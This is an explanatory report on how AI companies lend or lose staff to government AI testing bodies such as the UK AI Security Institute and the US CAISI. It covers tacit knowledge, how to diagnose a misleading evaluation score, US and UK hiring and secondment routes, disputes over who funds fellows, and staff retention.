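# Secondments, Rotations and Fellowships Between AI Companies and Government

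## What expertise do governments lack, and why try to get it by moving people?

Secondments, rotations and fellowships place people in government jobs for a limited time. A secondee keeps a post at their home employer and expects to return to it. A rotator serves a fixed term at an agency and then goes back to their home institution. A fellow takes a fixed-term placement, often selected and paid for by a third party such as a foundation. Governments used these arrangements for scientists long before they took an interest in AI. Since 2023 they have also looked for people from the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people mainly go to two small public bodies that test those models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

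Both bodies exist because the companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. As a result, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how readers interpret the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that set up AISI, similarly complained that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify them.

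Part of this gap is access, which a company can grant by handing over a model or a document. Another part is skill, which is harder to transfer. The two interact because outside evaluators usually have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they get inconsistent access, limited and often unverifiable information about the model, and days instead of weeks to do the work. An evaluator starting from scratch will spend most of those days learning how the model behaves.

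Governments have trouble hiring people with the skills they need. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to fixed pay scales and slow hiring, though it treats the shortage as a problem for any body that oversees AI, public or private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that governments are especially badly placed because the models change quickly and the work needs deep specialisation, and it concludes that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision. A temporary posting is meant to get around the hiring problem by bringing someone into an agency for a while, so the agency doesn't have to compete for their whole career.

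### Know-how that does not travel on paper

The usual reason given for moving a person, rather than having the company write down what its staff know, is tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, and that others learn mostly by working alongside them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea and summed it up in the remark that we can know more than we can tell.

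Its best-known demonstration is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the British sociologist of science Harry Collins followed a group of physics laboratories that were all trying to build the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. In a gas laser at ordinary air pressure, the electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem with very short pulses and announced its success early in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser was a good subject because it was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and because it was easy to tell whether it worked by whether it produced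 a beam.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved moving a person for some time, through a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls, often with more of both after a first attempt failed.

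The written accounts fell short partly because their writers did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only thanks to earlier experience, that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists a change in current), which everyone then considered unimportant. Collins described a related case in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, which made the lead up to the electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Laboratories could also overestimate a detail's importance. One could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought the design required, while an American laboratory successfully used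 lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The most telling result for governments is that every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Respondents twice described failing to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built one. An official who has read every technical report a company publishes is in much the same position, which is the best argument for bringing practitioners into government.

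The study has limits as a guide to AI. Collins acknowledged that he picked a case that suited his thesis, because the field was new and much of the skill was embodied in visible equipment. He did not claim that building the laser from written sources alone was impossible. Some of the knowledge also failed to spread because scientists withheld it, not because it was tacit. Those who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing further. Software also differs from lasers because a company can give an evaluator an exact copy of its test program, including every setting, so there is no equivalent of putting a capacitor in the wrong place. I think the analogy holds best for the judgement needed to interpret an odd result.

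Such skills can spread slowly when people have little contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western groups took about 20 years to repeat it, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

Contact can run in either direction. In Collins's study, the learners mostly travelled to the working laser, and the AI equivalent would be putting outside evaluators inside a company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, piloted this in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which describes the approach as feasible but still underdeveloped. Secondment into government instead sends people who build AI to the evaluators.

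### Diagnosing a low score

The most important skill here is diagnostic knowledge, which means being able to tell why a model behaved as it did or whether a test result can be trusted. The example below uses invented numbers to show what this involves.

Suppose a government team gives a new model 100 computer-security tasks and it solves 14. The team could wrongly report that the model is weak at hacking, when there are other possible reasons for the failures. The model may have declined some tasks, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, or a software fault may have cut it off. An experienced developer would read the transcripts of the 86 failures before drawing conclusions from the score.

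The software fault is the easiest to check, so it comes first. If 30 transcripts break off mid-command at almost exactly the same length, that suggests a limit in the test software, such as a timer or a cap on the model's output, because genuine failures end at varied points. Developers have usually seen this bug before, along with other mundane faults, such as a grading script that rejects a correct answer because of its formatting.

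The next failures to identify are refusals. Some are explicit. Others look like poor work, such as general advice in place of a solution, a plan with the decisive step missing, or an early verdict that the task is impossible. Someone who has trained models to refuse will recognise the stock phrases, and will also ask whether a separate filter outside the model blocked the reply. Suppose refusals account for 20 more failures. The cleanest check is to rerun those tasks on a version of the model without its safeguards. CAISI can often do this because developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. An evaluator without such a version has to rely on reading the model's replies.

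The prompting also matters, as does elicitation more broadly, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Models learn to use tools in a particular format. In 16 of the transcripts the model keeps issuing commands that the test environment does not recognise, and a developer would guess that it was trained with different tools. The remedy is to change one thing at a time and rerun the tasks, along with a few easy ones that the model can certainly do. If it fails those too, the set-up is at fault.

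The remaining 20 failures look like a lack of ability, because the model goes wrong at the same step however the evaluators word the task, and extra attempts and a hint don't help. A developer would also compare the result with the previous model's and, if the new model scored lower, would first suspect a problem with the test.

Of the 100 attempts, 66 were spoiled, so only 34 bear on the model's ability. It solved 14 of those 34, or 41%, but that isn't a safe estimate, because long tasks are both harder and more likely to hit a length limit. Before a rerun, the team knows only that the score should be between 14, if every spoiled attempt would have failed anyway, and 80, if every one would have succeeded. A minister who hears "14%" would be much more reassured than the evidence justifies. AISI's founding paper listed this kind of mistake, the tendency of evaluators to underestimate systems,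 among the research problems for the new institute.

Much of this procedure can be written on a page, and some of it can be built into software. AISI publishes its evaluation tools, including a package called Inspect, for anyone to use. If checklists and shared tools can supply most of the skill, the case for moving people is weaker, because governments need access and time more than they need secondees. But a checklist covers only the faults that somebody has already met. It is less help in deciding which of a dozen oddities to spend an afternoon on when only three days are left. How much of the skill checklists and tools can supply is an empirical question, and the answer may well change as the tools improve.

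### The two institutes

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the time of its international summit on AI safety, to succeed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or decide on releases. It has tested models for misuse in cyberattacks and in biology or chemistry, for the strength of their safeguards, and for abilities that might let them escape human control. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It lists more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies, and £66 million in funding per financial year.

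The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month, November 2023, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI, which was to be industry's main point of contact in government. By May 2026, when it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It concentrates on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms its latest name, which matches a September 2026 executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the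 federal government's preferred term for AI, though the older acronym is still more convenient. The centre is much smaller than its British counterpart. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and noted that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

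Neither body can force a company to submit a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. Events can quickly override that goodwill, as they did in autumn 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) then reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US testers had seen them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the US government had dropped the request by 12 October. An institute that cannot demand explanations from a company has more reason to want staff who can work things out for themselves.

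### What comes with the person

Governments can also get expertise by training their own staff, hiring contractors, or bringing in academics, and AISI funds outside research teams through more than £15 million in grants. Most of these people have weaker ties to AI companies, but few have debugged an unreleased model inside one.

People with current company experience have done that, but they also have friends and former managers at the firm whose model is being tested. They may hold its shares or restricted stock units, which are shares the company promises to deliver in instalments as long as the person stays employed. A secondee also has a job to go back to, and so a reason to care what the employer thinks of the evaluation. Conflict-of-interest rules limit some of these problems but have drawbacks.

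Recent work at an AI company tends to give people both the skills governments need and a conflict of interest. Someone who left a company last month knows its current models but still has fresh ties there. Governments can more easily trust someone who left five years ago and sold all their shares, but that person may never have worked on anything like the model being tested.

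## What are the routes from an AI company into government, and how does each work?

People who build AI can enter government after resigning, on unpaid leave, or while their company still pays them. The arrangements differ in who employs the person, who pays them, how long the posting lasts, what work they may do, and whether both sides expect them to return to the company. Governments set up most of these arrangements for other purposes, such as borrowing professors or modernising old software, so they often suit AI testing poorly.

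### Ordinary and fixed-term hiring

The simplest route is to resign from the company and join the civil service on a government salary. In December 2025 CAISI invited software engineers, AI researchers, measurement specialists and experts in cybersecurity and biology to register their interest. It offered federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits.

An official hired this way can do anything the post involves, including judging a company's model and managing other testers, unless shares they still own create a conflict of interest. A fixed-term appointment works the same way but ends after a set period, usually one to four years in the US federal government. The company has no duty to take the person back. Many could return anyway, because AI companies compete hard for experienced staff, but they have no particular job waiting for them while they write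 up an evaluation.

The main drawback, besides pay, is delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, a legal analysis from early 2026, estimates that standard federal hiring takes about 100 days and that security clearance takes two to six months or more for the average recruit. If one follows the other, the person can't do classified work for five to nine months or more, a long time for someone hired partly for their knowledge of the latest models. Agencies can speed up hiring with Schedule A, a hiring authority that lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. They can shorten the wait for clearance by granting interim clearances, though they do so unevenly.

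### The US Tech Force

The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025 and aims to recruit about 1,000 people a year, compared with the around 250 people the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year. Most Tech Force recruits are early-career engineers and data scientists on two-year terms. A much smaller number are experienced engineering managers from partner companies, who lead and mentor the early-career staff.

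OPM tests and screens Tech Force applicants and sends lists of candidates to agencies. The agencies choose whom to hire, employ them under Schedule A, assign their projects and pay them from existing budgets, because Congress had set aside no money for the programme. Defense One's *Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to recruit workers to two-year jobs* gave salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, while Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* gave $135,000 to $195,000. Recruits enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the government's main pay scale, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with the programme told the outlet that applicants ranged from recent graduates to people who had worked for a few years, and lacked the experience usual at that grade. This suggests that few of them have spent long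 at an AI company.

The Tech Force managers are closer to what a testing body would want. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion that OPM requested, describes their postings. The company nominates an employee, who takes one to two years of unpaid leave and works for an agency on a government salary. The person formally remains a company employee, and the opinion allows company shares awarded earlier to keep vesting during the leave. One version of the leave policy that the department considered also continues company health insurance for up to 13 months but pauses retirement contributions. OPM told the department that Tech Force members would work on "discrete technology projects" outside policymaking, and asked it to assume that they would stay out of any matter affecting their own company.

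The first 29 partner companies included OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to OPM. OPM later announced nine more, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Anthropic is on neither list. Partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary service and help recruits find private-sector jobs afterwards.

Recruitment has run well behind schedule. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to fill the first cohort of 1,000 as early as the end of March 2026. By May agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, ten of whom had started work, and by June about 60 had started. On 17 November Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An OPM spokesperson said the programme would still reach 1,000.

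Kupor's figure doesn't separate company managers from everyone else, and the managers have probably been much slower to arrive. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that OPM was recruiting more than 100 of them and that several ethics lawyers objected to the idea. Three or four were onboarding in May. By June, the first had recently started, at OPM itself, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

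The delays seem to come mostly from the agencies' own hiring processes. Personnel offices weren't used to hiring from a central list, and some wrongly thought they had to give laid-off federal workers priority. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that even if OPM sent her 300 people, her personnel office might take a month to bring them on board. An official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, blamed the preference that federal hiring gives to veterans, and spent time on administrative leave after saying so online. The earlier Presidential Management Fellows scheme worked in much the same way, with OPM selecting finalists and leaving agencies to hire them. In the ten years before the scheme ended in 2025, about half of the finalists never got a federal post.

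Even at full strength, the Tech Force wouldn't supply many model testers, because its listed projects are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. The Institute for Law & AI argues that evaluating advanced models would suit the programme and might attract stronger applicants. The programme's design doesn't rule this out, since the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is a participating agency. But an OpenAI manager posted to CAISI would have to stay out of any test of an OpenAI model, where their knowledge would be most useful.

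Recruits can stay in government after their two years if an agency will hire them. Kupor expects many to leave for the private sector, although OPM's *ICYMI*, a summary of a television interview, also quotes him as wanting such talent in government for the long term. The Institute for Law & AI suggests giving those who finish the programme a status that lets agencies hire them without open competition for up to three years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, November 2026) describes a House bill with a similar aim. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) also promised more programmes in which private-sector staff take leave to work in government, and Kevin Hennecken, who leads the Tech Force, wants to send federal staff to companies as well.

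### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Universities have a much older way of lending people to federal agencies, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows temporary assignments in both directions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) defines who may take part. Eligible organisations include state, local and tribal governments, universities and colleges, federally funded research centres, associations of state and local governments or officials, and non-profits one of whose main functions is to offer services such as research or advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

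An ordinary company doesn't qualify, because Congress wrote the Act to move skills between levels of government and the institutions that work with them. An engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind therefore can't come to CAISI on an assignment. The engineer could resign, take a career post at a university and become eligible after 90 days, but would then be on loan from the university and have a job there to go back to.

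An agency can agree to an assignment of up to two years for those who qualify, and extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their original employer for at least 12 months. The assignment ends automatically if the person stops working for that employer.

*Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined four agencies that GAO expected to use the Act often. All their outside participants came on detail, so the organization lending them remained their employer. The agency and the lender negotiated how to split the cost, considering how much time the person would spend and which side would benefit more. The National Science Foundation, whose "rotators" are the best-known users of the Act, asks lenders to pay at least 10% of the cost of full-time assignments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's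 *IPA case study*.

The work can be quite senior. The agencies in the audit brought in scientists and professors to lead technical projects, and OPM's guidance allows people on assignment to supervise federal employees. Officials liked the flexibility and low cost, but outside participants made up less than 1% of these agencies' civilian workforce in any year. OPM lacked data on how often the whole government used the Act.

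The route could still matter for AI, because some research non-profits can lend staff through it. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, has placed fellows in agencies this way. A non-profit that tests AI models might also qualify if advising governments were one of its principal functions. Its staff may have studied several companies' models, but they would bring an outside evaluator's experience rather than a developer's.

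The Partnership for Public Service notes in *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* that Congress has passed only a few laws letting agencies exchange staff with companies. The Defense Department has the most developed arrangements. Its Public-Private Talent Experience, which the Department of Defense (2025) promoted to its technical workforce, places company staff in the department and department staff in companies. Under the law behind it, the company keeps paying its employee, who may stay for three months to two years, extendable to four. The employee may not do "inherently governmental" work, meaning decisions that only officials may make. This is a true secondment, but the law does not cover the Commerce Department.

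### Guest researchers at NIST

CAISI has one way to bring in people whom a company still employs. It can host them as associates, the visiting researchers on whom its parent agency, NIST, relies heavily. Physics Today (2026) gives figures of some 2,800 employees and 3,200 associates at NIST's Maryland headquarters, and 560 employees and 940 associates in Boulder, Colorado, for a total of about 3,400 employees and 4,100 associates.

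For-profit companies can sponsor employees to work at NIST as domestic guest researchers under the agency's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015). Guest researchers must be technically qualified US citizens who have a sponsor or are self-employed. They work with NIST staff on a project of mutual interest for a fixed period that NIST can extend. They waive any claim to federal pay unless they already work for the government or under a federal grant or contract, so a company's employee normally stays on the company's payroll. The arrangement is effectively a secondment, and the employee returns to the company when the project ends.

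These terms restrict model testing, however. Unless NIST makes an explicit exception, an associate can't work on projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets, and an unreleased AI model contains many. An engineer on loan from one AI company could help CAISI write security guidelines or improve its statistics, but would need special permission to work on a competitor's model. The terms come from a 2015 form that predates CAISI, and the centre may use different ones for its own visitors.

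A company that signs a joint research agreement with NIST may also send a researcher to work there, and a NIST researcher may work at the company if the company agrees. Hosting a NIST researcher is closer to how know-how spread in the laser study.

NIST may also know too little about its visitors' other ties. GAO found that it asked domestic associates only about their employment and affiliations, while foreign associates also had to disclose other positions, research funding and any part in foreign talent-recruitment programmes. Foreign researchers, of whom AI companies employ many, have also faced confusion over how long they can stay. In early 2026 NIST staff learned of unpublished three-year limits on foreign researchers' stays. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, the acting director wrote in March that no such limit existed.

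### Secondment into the UK civil service

British departments can borrow staff directly from companies. On an inward secondment, the home employer normally keeps paying the salary and recovers some or all of it from the department. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment on merit, lets departments take secondees for up to two years without an open competition. Secondees follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and return to their employer at the end. An AI developer could therefore lend an engineer to AISI without the workarounds an American agency would need.

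The department and the company negotiate who pays for the secondment, and this can become controversial. In the energy sector, for example, the Guardian reported in 2011 that companies had lent the government around 50 staff over four years, some of them free of charge. A free secondee saves public money but is paid only by the company.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 inside the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, can draw on a similar custom called *shukkō*. Japanese employers often use it to lend staff to other organisations. The employee keeps a link to the home company, and the two organisations agree how to divide the wages. The institute's first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and kept an executive role there. The institute has therefore been willing to use someone who still belongs to a company, though Sompo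 uses AI and doesn't develop the most capable models. It is unclear how much the institute relies on other company staff or who pays them.

### Part-time service

Some secondments are part-time, which a company may find easier than giving up an employee for two years. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has run one such scheme, Industry 100, since 2017. After security clearance, people from industry work at the centre for between a day a month and a day a week, and their employers continue to pay them. They help with work such as threat assessments and guidance for particular industries.

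Part-time secondment helps people keep up with AI, since someone who spends four days a week on current models at their company won't fall behind. But Industry 100 works partly because the government and the companies face the same attackers. In AI testing, the government examines the company's own product, and a part-time secondee might return to the company the next day having seen a rival's model or the questions in next month's test. AISI could still use such people to design test methods or help interpret odd results from older models.

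The US Army has tried part-time service at a much more senior level. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI chief research officer who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

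The four keep their civilian careers and serve about 120 hours a year (15 working days) as Army reservists. They advise the Army on adopting technology and recruiting technical people, and the Army said they would stay out of matters involving their own companies. Three weeks a year may be enough for a senior executive to give useful advice, but it wouldn't be enough to run an evaluation. Senior executives also don't usually debug models.

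Civilian agencies can similarly appoint special government employees, who work up to 130 days a year, with or without pay, and can often keep an outside job.

### Fellowships

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which began in 2012, is the fellowship closest to ordinary employment, because the fellows are federal employees on federal salaries. GSA recruits experienced technologists for a year, with a possible extension, and places them in agencies to lead particular projects. GSA announced a new class in 2026, emphasising the administration's priority projects.

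GSA also runs the U.S. Digital Corps for people at the start of their careers. It hires fellows at a starting salary of $86,000 and lends them to other agencies, hoping they will move into permanent jobs. U.S. Digital Corps' *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026) describes fellows at more than a dozen agencies. As of May 2026, however, the programme had not admitted a new class since President Trump returned to office.

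Outside organisations run most of the fellowships in Congress. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists with members and committees since 2016, usually for about a year. It pays the fellows, and the congressional office decides what they work on. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs a similar fellowship for people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It trains fellows and places them in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years.

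Meta funds a UK government fellowship that doesn't depend on the company lending staff. The government announced the Open-Source AI Fellowship in July 2025, and Meta gave $1 million for it through the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows spend 12 months from January 2026 with the government's in-house AI team, building tools for public services from openly available models such as Meta's Llama.

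Few fellows seem to come from the companies that build the most capable models. The Digital Corps recruits people who have just started work. The congressional programmes mostly attract scientists, engineers from other parts of the technology industry, and people who want a career in policy. A mid-career employee of an AI company would usually have to take a large pay cut and resign, whereas Tech Force managers get a leave of absence. This is an inference, and data on fellows' previous employers, which programmes could publish, would be better evidence.

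Fellowships bring general technical competence to places that have very little of it. A fellow with a doctorate in machine learning can tell a senator's office whether a company's testing claims make sense, which questions to ask at a hearing and whom to call about the answers. This helps the people who write laws and set budgets for testing bodies, but it doesn't equip those bodies to work out why a model got a particular score.

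### The dispute over who pays fellows

Congressional offices can take fellows whose salaries are paid by outside funders. This practice became publicly controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was paying, through Horizon, for fellows in congressional offices and agencies that were working on AI policy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance the foundation.

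Critics objected partly to the ideas they thought came with Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation had long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics feared that its fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also pointed to its connections with AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had close personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. Some proposals to reduce catastrophic risk, such as licences for developers of powerful models, might also have protected large companies from smaller competitors.

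Horizon replied that it didn't promote particular policies, that its fellows held a range of views, and that the host offices chose their fellows and directed their work. Open Philanthropy said it didn't decide who became a fellow or where they went.

These replies are a good answer to the charge that the funder controlled the fellows, and Politico did not document a fellow acting on a funder's instructions. They are a weaker answer to the worry about selection, because a foundation that pays only for fellows in the subjects it cares about will influence which subjects Congress has expertise in, even if it never speaks to the fellows. How much this matters depends on what the offices would have done otherwise. If the alternative was a staffer with no technical training and a stack of briefings from company lobbyists, the fellow was probably an improvement.

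Company money raises the same problem more sharply. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science was placing in Senate offices. The association said the companies had no say over the fellows. To avoid both kinds of funder, Congress would have to pay for more technical staff itself.

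### The routes compared

| Route | Employer during the posting | Who pays | Length | Work allowed | Return to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or fixed-term hiring | Government | Government | Permanent, or usually 1–4 years (US) | Anything in the post, subject to conflict rules | Not expected |
| Tech Force, early-career recruits | Host agency | Host agency | 2 years | Mostly software and data modernisation | Usually no company to return to; many expected to move to industry |
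| Tech Force, company managers | Host agency, while on leave from the company | Host agency; company shares may keep vesting | 1–2 years | Technology projects outside policymaking; nothing affecting own company | Yes |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Usually the lender; ordinary companies not eligible | Shared by negotiation | Up to 2 years, plus 2 | Broad, including some supervision of staff | Yes, to the lender |
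| Defense Department exchange | Company | Company | 3 months to 2 years; up to 4 with extensions | No inherently governmental work | Yes |
| NIST guest researcher | Company or other sponsor | Sponsor | Set by agreement | Joint research; other firms' trade secrets off limits by default | Yes |
| UK inward secondment | Company | Company, often repaid by the department | Up to 2 years | Set by agreement, under the Civil Service Code | Yes |
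| Industry 100 | Company | Company | 1 day a month to 1 day a week | Joint cybersecurity work | Never leaves |
| Detachment 201 | Army Reserve, alongside the civilian job | Army, for reserve duty | About 120 hours a year | Advice; nothing involving own company | Never leaves |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Government | Government | 1 year, extendable | Agency technology projects | Not expected |
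| TechCongress and Horizon | Fellowship organisation, in most cases | Fellowship organisation, with foundation money | About 1 year; up to 2 at Horizon | Policy work directed by the host | Not expected |
| UK Open-Source AI Fellowship | Placement in the government's AI team | Meta's grant, through the Alan Turing Institute | 12 months | Building public-service tools | Not expected |

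## Whom have the UK and US institutes hired from AI companies, and have they kept them?

The best-known people to move from AI companies to the two institutes left their companies for government jobs rather than going on secondment. Their reasons for joining and leaving are still relevant, because a company engineer on secondment would face many of the same attractions and frustrations. AISI has kept its senior recruits from industry for a fairly long time. CAISI has attracted researchers of similar standing, but it has lost three directors since early 2025, one of them within days, reportedly because of where he used to work.

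### AISI's growth since 2023

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. He wrote in its first progress report that, when he arrived, the department hosting it had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced models. By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute's own count of more than 100 covers only technical staff, and AISI's *About* page lists separate teams for policy, operations and strategy.

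Neither count shows how many of these people have worked at an AI company. Some of the institute's prominent staff apparently haven't. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. He went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team has broken through safeguards that OpenAI built, so leading this kind of work evidently doesn't require a career at an AI company.

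Company experience is easier to see among senior leaders. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and joined the UK taskforce in 2023. She also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Alignment is the problem of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The research director, Chris Summerfield, is an Oxford academic.

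Leung had worked on governance, which covers how a company should make decisions about its models and how governments should oversee them. That experience is useful to an institute that negotiates with companies for access. Irving had run technical research on models, so his background is closer to the diagnostic knowledge that governments lack.

AISI's researchers do not receive information from the companies about how the leading models are trained, The New York Times reported. This makes experience training similar models more valuable, because people who have it can at least make an informed guess.

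### Why Irving joined

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for taking a government job in April 2024 after about ten years in AI. First, he thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He considered many methods promising, but each still had conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. Second, he thought governments could help by making the risks public and by coordinating companies, which he believed mostly meant well but were under constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution.

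He also thought he would have more influence at AISI than on a company's safety team, because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

Irving had a personal reason as well. Safety research inside a company also speeds up AI progress in general. He thought the benefits often outweighed this, but he found the trade-off uncomfortable to live with every day. It was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

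He doesn't list salary among his reasons, and he mentions perks only in a joke that some things matter more than a free lunch. His essay is one person's account, and it is partly a recruitment advertisement, since it is on AISI's website and ends by inviting readers to apply. But it suggests that AISI appeals most to people who already worry about where AI is heading. Such people may be more common on companies' safety teams than among the engineers who build and run the models, so an institute that recruits this way may end up with plenty of alignment researchers and few people who have spent years fixing training runs.

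Irving came to spend most of his time at AISI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and specifically on the risk of humans losing control of AI. He also advises on evaluations, but diagnosing test results is not his main job either. When he was deciding whether to join, other people were already covering evaluations, so he asked what he would work on. When asked for his own ideas, he filled a whiteboard with topics. A government that hires a senior researcher from a company may therefore get a research leader and still need someone to read the test transcripts.

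### Pay and the "tour of duty"

AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reported that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some staff described their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty", which suggests a temporary stay.

AISI could probably afford to pay more. If all 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the institute's £66 million annual funding. Pension contributions and payroll taxes would raise the cost, and the institute also funds research grants. Still, the ceiling seems to result from civil service pay policy rather than a shortage of money.

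The ceiling is also close to the top salary in the US Tech Force. CAISI's pay scales may differ from the Tech Force's, but the gap between the two institutes probably has much more to do with how many people each can employ than with individual salaries.

An institute that relies on tours of duty has to keep recruiting. To keep its headcount steady, the number of people it must hire each year is its headcount divided by the average length of stay. For example, a hypothetical institute with 100 staff needs 50 recruits a year if they stay for two years on average, and 25 if they stay for four. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of retention. An institute that replaced half its staff every year could still report 100 employees, while losing much of the know-how that its experienced people had built up by working together.

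Hiring delays make this worse. Suppose a post takes six months to fill, because of hiring procedures and security clearance, and each person stays two years. If recruitment starts only when somebody leaves, the post is empty for six months in every 30, or a fifth of the time.

### Who has stayed at AISI

The evidence on retention is clearest for senior people. Leung was still chief technology officer in May 2026, more than two years after she joined. AISI's website still listed Irving as chief scientist well over a year after he arrived. Hogarth has been chair since 2023. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

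In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute, its top administrative job, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer. De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, and earlier founded a start-up that helped households with their bills. Nate Burnikell, who had worked in government departments for a decade, became chief strategy officer.

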